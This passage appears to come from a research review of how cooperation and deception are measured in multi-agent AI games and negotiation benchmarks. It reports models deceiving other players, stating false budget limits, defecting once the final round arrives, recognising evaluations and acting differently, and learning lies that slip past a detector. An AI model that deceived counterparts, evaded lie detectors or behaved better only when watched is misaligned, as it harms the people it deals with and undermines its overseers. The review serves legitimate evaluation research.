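In a small game, researchers can work out from the payoffs which dispositions it rewards. If everyone in Four Bridges avoids the death room, two players can have a room each while the other two share, for a total of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the informed agent lies to lure another player into the death room, the other three can have a room each, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. The lie lowers the group's total by one point, but the informed agent no longer risks having to share. A selfish player who expected to be believed would therefore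 lie.

Larger games need an experiment. Researchers can train one agent that may send any message and another whose false statements a filter blocks, then calculate

temptation = V(free) − V(honest),

where V is the agent's average score with the same competent partners. A clearly positive result means that the game rewards deception. A result near zero is weaker evidence, because training may have missed the lies that work. It is worth repeating the comparison with credulous partners, who can make lying profitable in a game where it would otherwise fail.

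### Can all players gain, and does the score notice?

Researchers can test whether a game lets everyone gain together by training one group of agents to maximize their own points and another to maximize the group's total. If every player does better in the second group, the game offers joint gains. Haggling over price alone barely passes this test, because the players gain jointly only by closing the deal.

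A score may leave out joint gains even when the game contains them. An easy check is to halve the partner's points in the results of a finished game and recalculate the agent's score. If the score stays the same, it does not count the partner's payoff.

Even a score based on a fair division can fail this check. In games about dividing items, Hua and colleagues compare z, the fraction of the maximum points that a player gets, with a reference point m. This is the most the player could get from an efficient division in which neither player would rather have the other's items. The reward is

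r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)],

where σ is the usual S-shaped curve.

In the earlier example of Mia and Leo, Mia could take both books and both hats, worth all 10 of her points. Leo would still prefer his two balls, which are worth 6 points to him, to her items, which are worth 4 to him. Mia's reference point is therefore 1. By this formula, the deal that gives each of them 8 points earns her a reward of 0.53, and the bluff that gives her 10 and Leo 6 earns her 1. Leo's values help set the reference point before the game starts, but what he gets has no effect on her reward. A team might want this in an agent that represents a client, but a high reward would not show that the agent had cooperated.

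### Are there unfamiliar and hostile partners?

Cross-play provides unfamiliar partners, but they may all be friendly. To test for exploitability, researchers can freeze the agent, train an exploiter against it and compare the exploiter's score with an ordinary partner's. The difference is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better exploiter might gain more.

Testing models only with cooperative partners can hide their ability to protect themselves against a defector, however many games they play, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) show in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four open models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When asked to answer without reasoning first, the three larger models always cooperated with one another, but they ended up defecting almost every time against the smallest model, which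 nearly always defected.

A hostile partner may also lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rate agents on both honesty and credulity. The credulity scale runs from 0, for an agent that ignores everything its opponent claims, to 4, for one that trusts its opponent completely against its own interest. Both ratings are useful because an honest agent can be gullible.

### Does anyone check the promises?

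Researchers can test whether a benchmark's score depends on players keeping their promises by editing a message in a finished game so that a player breaks a promise it originally kept, while leaving all moves unchanged. For instance, if a player said "I'll go North" and went North, researchers could change the message to "I'll go South." If the score stays the same, it does not depend on whether that promise was kept.

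Casey and colleagues check messages in two steps. Three language models first label each message without knowing who sent it, the sender's role, which room was deadly or how the game ended. A fixed rule then combines the labels with the facts of the game. Separating the steps prevents a model from reading deceit into a harmless message because its sender did well. The three models' labels led to the same classification in 346 of 392 games, and human annotators agreed with the final result 85% of the time in a smaller sample.

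The deception rate depends heavily on how deception is defined. Casey and colleagues also count staying silent, or going along with a plan that sends someone into the death room, as deception. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both have a deception rate of 100%, but Grok's deception took this passive form in 69% of its games, whereas Claude actively proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its games. The paper sensibly reports the categories separately.

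*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) scores reasoning as well as actions and messages. The study tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 games, from a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma to a small version of Werewolf. Each player gets three scores from 0 to 100. Fixed rules turn moves and payoffs into a behaviour score, B. Claude Opus 4.5 rates the reasons a player gives for its decisions to produce a reasoning score, R. For the communication score, C, a language model labels each message as one of 15 acts, such as a promise, a threat or misdirection. C also reflects whether the player's words match its later actions.

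The benchmark then measures how far the three scores disagree:

spread = √{[(B − μ)² + (R − μ)² + (C − μ)²] / 3},

where μ is their average. In a simple form of poker, GPT-5 pro scored 88 for behaviour, 92 for reasoning and 60 for communication, a spread of about 14. Xie and colleagues found similar gaps in other models built for long reasoning, which planned well but communicated poorly.

The extra scores can reveal changes that a count of broken promises would miss. In one example, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing which round would be the last. Kimi cooperated nine times, then defected. It had stayed friendly but avoided a clear promise about the final round, so there was no broken promise to count. However, the rating for self-interest in its reasoning rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last, while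 the rating for how firmly it committed itself fell from 79 to 55 to 22. A simple count would be enough to catch the defection in another example, where an agent promised in round 9 to "keep cooperating to the end" and defected in round 10.

The spread does not measure honesty, though, because a player that scores 20 on everything has a spread of zero, and a large spread may only mean that a player writes unhelpful messages. The reasoning score also covers only what a model writes down, which may not be what drives its choices, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

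They also conclude that people are markedly more consistent than models, especially in the hardest games. But in their averages for those games, Claude Opus 4.5 scored at least as high as people, with 84.7 to 86.8 on the three measures compared with 77.5 to 84.7. Averages can hide disagreement within single games, but the claim fits the long-reasoning models much better than it fits Claude.

Xie and colleagues treat deception as a warning sign and say that the benchmark does not reward it just because it succeeds. That is a good policy, but it is hard to apply fully to Werewolf, one of the benchmark's games, because the werewolves must hide their role to win.

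### Is the agent kind or just incompetent?

An agent that never betrays anyone may not have noticed that it could. Researchers can test this by telling the same model to win at its partner's expense. If it exploits the partner only when told to, its usual restraint is a disposition, but if it cannot exploit anyone even then, its good record is weak evidence of one. Incompetence can also look like malice, as when a Diplomacy player promises support but writes the order incorrectly.

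A competent agent may cooperate only because it expects something in return. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) separate this motive from others using a simulated platform where models earn credits by doing tasks. Each model pays 10 credits a round to keep running and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of work that pay different amounts to itself and another model. In one version, the other model never learns about the choice, while in another, future partners can see the record.

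GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits when its choices were public, so reputation explains part of its generosity. Claude Fable 5.1 valued the other model's credits about as much as its own whether or not its choices were public, which suggests that its generosity was not just a way to get something in return. Perrault and Wilder warn that describing the task differently can change these models' behaviour dramatically.

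The warning seems justified. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, acted deceptively in all 49 of its games of Four Bridges. The versions may differ, but a team that ran only one of these two tests could easily misjudge how such a model treats others.

### Does the model know the game or recognise the test?

Models are trained on a great deal of text about famous games, so they may respond to a game's wording instead of its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by changing the wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they removed the game's name but kept the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models still always cooperated. When they also renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. In six newly generated dilemmas with these neutral labels, cooperation ranged from 0% to 39%.

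The smallest model cooperated 2% of the time when the game was named and 51% when it was not. Newer models than these may depend less on familiar words, but the test is easy to repeat.

Researchers should also vary the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change the strategic problem, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that the scale affects how much models cooperate, and that the effect varies by model and language. If a new label or scale changes the result, the range of cooperation rates is more informative than any single rate.

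A separate problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because it thinks researchers are watching. Perrault and Wilder counted how often models mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation. GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of ordinary responses and in 46% when told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 4% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Because models often didn't mention a test even when told about one, these counts are a minimum for how often they recognised one, particularly for the Claude and GPT models, which provide only summaries of their reasoning.

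Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative when Perrault and Wilder told them about the evaluation, but the same prompt said that success meant earning credits. A better comparison would mention the test without changing the goal.

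### Comparing the environments

The table below describes each environment as researchers normally use it. The "Goodwill" column shows whether a researcher can distinguish goodwill from incompetence, and the last column covers whether the agent already knows the game and whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

| Environment | Would a perfect player deceive? | Can all gain? | Does the score count others? | Unfamiliar and hostile partners? | Are messages checked? | Goodwill? | Known game or obvious test? |
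|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | No: the team shares one score | Yes: every point helps everyone | Yes: all payoffs are equal | Unfamiliar only: nobody gains by harming the team | By the rules: hints must be true | No: selfish players help too | Yes: players publish their conventions |
| Overcooked | No: chefs share every point | Yes: each soup pays both | Yes: all payoffs are equal | Mostly unfamiliar: studies rarely include saboteurs | No: the standard game has no messages | No: selfish chefs help too | Partly: researchers reuse five kitchens |
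| Standard Diplomacy | Often: a late betrayal can pay | No: the total is fixed | No: rivals' gains lower a player's share | Both possible: rivalry is built in | Only with an added detector | Poorly: bad orders look like betrayal | Yes: it is famous for betrayal |
| Welfare Diplomacy | Sometimes: disarmed neighbours are tempting | Yes: all can disarm | Yes: group welfare includes everyone | Only if added: most games use copies | No: the score uses only points | Partly: an exploiter exposes passivity but not its cause | Partly: the rules are newer but the board is famous |
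| Multi-issue bargaining | Sometimes: feigned interests can win concessions | Yes: players value items differently | Usually not: agents keep their own points | Only if added: many agents train with one partner | Only with an added judge | Partly: gifts help the partner, blunders may help nobody | Partly: new values are easy to generate but the format is common |
| Melting Pot | Sometimes: actions can mislead even without speech | Usually: a few games are zero-sum | No: it averages focal players only | Yes: held-out partners include free-riders | No: agents cannot talk | Poorly: agents may fail to learn the game | Unlikely: most agents learn from scratch |
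| Concordia | Sometimes: agents can talk partners into bad choices | Yes: designers chose scenarios with mutual gains | Not in the 2024 contest: it used individual returns | Yes: some held-out partners are uncooperative | No: the contest scored outcomes | Poorly: agents lost track of their goals | Partly: the stories are new but contain classic dilemmas |
| Hidden-role games | Yes: the hidden side must mislead | No: one side loses | Teammates only: they win together | Always hostile: opponents may also be new | Not by win rate, though known roles make lies easy to check | No: the role requires deception | Yes: Werewolf is famous and openly a game |

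No environment meets every criterion, but some failures are easier to fix than others. Researchers can add unfamiliar partners to a bargaining game or a lie detector to Diplomacy without changing the rules. To give Hanabi players a reason to lie, however, researchers would have to give them different interests, which would make it a different game.

### The case for testing single properties

Cecilia Elena Tilli raises a more basic objection in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, arguing that cooperation in simulated dilemmas is poor evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games leave too much out, while complex ones make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also react to irrelevant wording, have learned the classic games and may detect that they are being evaluated. A model that is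 bad at pursuing its goals may also look cooperative by accident.

Current models are much more capable than those Tilli had in mind, so the last point is now weaker. The other points still have good support, including from the "Circle" and "Square" experiment.

Tilli proposes testing single properties instead and lists 27 of them. They include whether an agent keeps commitments even when it loses by doing so, whether it can judge who is trustworthy and how easily others can exploit it. To test the first, researchers could use dozens of short tasks about loans, deliveries and shared work, so that no single story or choice of words decides the result. Other studies would examine how each property affects what happens when agents interact.

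Testing properties separately is a good way to find out why an agent cooperates, but properties can behave differently in combination. GPT-4 could recognise threats in standard Diplomacy, yet it stayed trusting in Welfare Diplomacy while neighbours took its supply centres. Separate tests of threat recognition and peacefulness might have missed this. Short tasks can also look like tests to the agent. Researchers eventually have to put agents in a group to learn how a property affects the group.

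Tilli accepts much of this, writing that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another, and that a missing or badly defined property could undermine the analysis. Tilli therefore allows whole scenarios as a check. Researchers first use the agents' properties to predict how a group will fare, then run the scenario to test the prediction. They would learn from a failed prediction that their list of properties is incomplete, which they could not learn from a leaderboard ranking.

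### A worked choice: training a negotiating assistant

Suppose a team is building an assistant that will negotiate supply contracts for small businesses. It should get its clients good terms, but it will meet the same suppliers repeatedly and must not lie to them. The team rejects Hanabi and Overcooked because they contain nothing to bargain over, and hidden-role games because they reward lying. With Diplomacy, much of the training would be about moving armies.

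Multi-issue bargaining fits best. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which a buyer and a seller usually settle seven to ten terms. They want opposite things on three to five of these, such as price. On the rest, each privately has a preference and a sense of how much the term matters, so they can trade concessions.

In the original game, a seller that fails to reach a deal scores less than it would under its worst possible contract, so it should accept any contract rather than run out of time. The one change in the modified version is that each side has an alternative offer, and in some games the alternatives are so good that no contract can beat both. An agent can then learn when to walk away.

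The team next needs a rule about lies. In an example from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a trained buyer with a budget of $56 says of a $30 offer, "I can go no higher." Zhu and colleagues told their judge to treat a false limit as a lie, but not a vague remark that the budget is tight. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) counts false promises, untrue claims and important omissions, but excludes behaviour that can be a legitimate negotiating tactic. The team decides to let its assistant keep its limit private but not state a false one.

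It then subtracts a penalty, c, from the reward whenever a detector finds a lie. If a lie raises the reward by g on average and the detector catches a fraction p of lies, lying stops paying only when

p × c > g.

With a gain of 0.1 and a detector that catches one lie in four, the penalty must be above 0.4. Training may also teach the assistant to write lies that this detector misses, so the team keeps a different detector for the final tests.

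The assistant trains with several models, including one that concedes too easily and one that invents rival offers. The team reserves all scheduling games for testing. Another price game would be too easy a test, because Hua and colleagues found that haggling skills carry over well between price games. Choosing a meeting time has a different structure and gives the assistant new promises to keep, such as a later slot offered in return for an early one.

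Like the Diplomacy agent that broke contracts only when it gained by doing so, an assistant can look honest overall. If it makes 100 promises and would gain by breaking only 5 of them, it can break 4 of those 5 and still keep 96% of its promises. The team therefore counts only the promises that the assistant would gain by breaking and reports the share it keeps, which is 20% in this example.

Before running the scheduling games, the team tests individual properties and writes down a prediction for each of two candidate assistants. It expects Assistant B to keep its word but give in to partners who fake urgency. Suppose the results are as follows, with all available gains set to 1.

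| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Client's gain | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Supplier's gain | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Joint gain | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Extra gain for an exploiter | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tempting promises kept in contract games | 88% | 93% |
| Tempting promises kept in scheduling games | 52% | 90% |

Assistant B is the better starting point, even though Assistant A gains more for the client. A breaks almost half the promises it is tempted to break in the new kind of game, so its good record in the contract games was mostly a habit specific to those games. B is not ready for release, because an exploiter can take too much from it. The team should train B with more partners who fake urgency, then test it on another kind of game it has not seen, since the scheduling results have now influenced its training.
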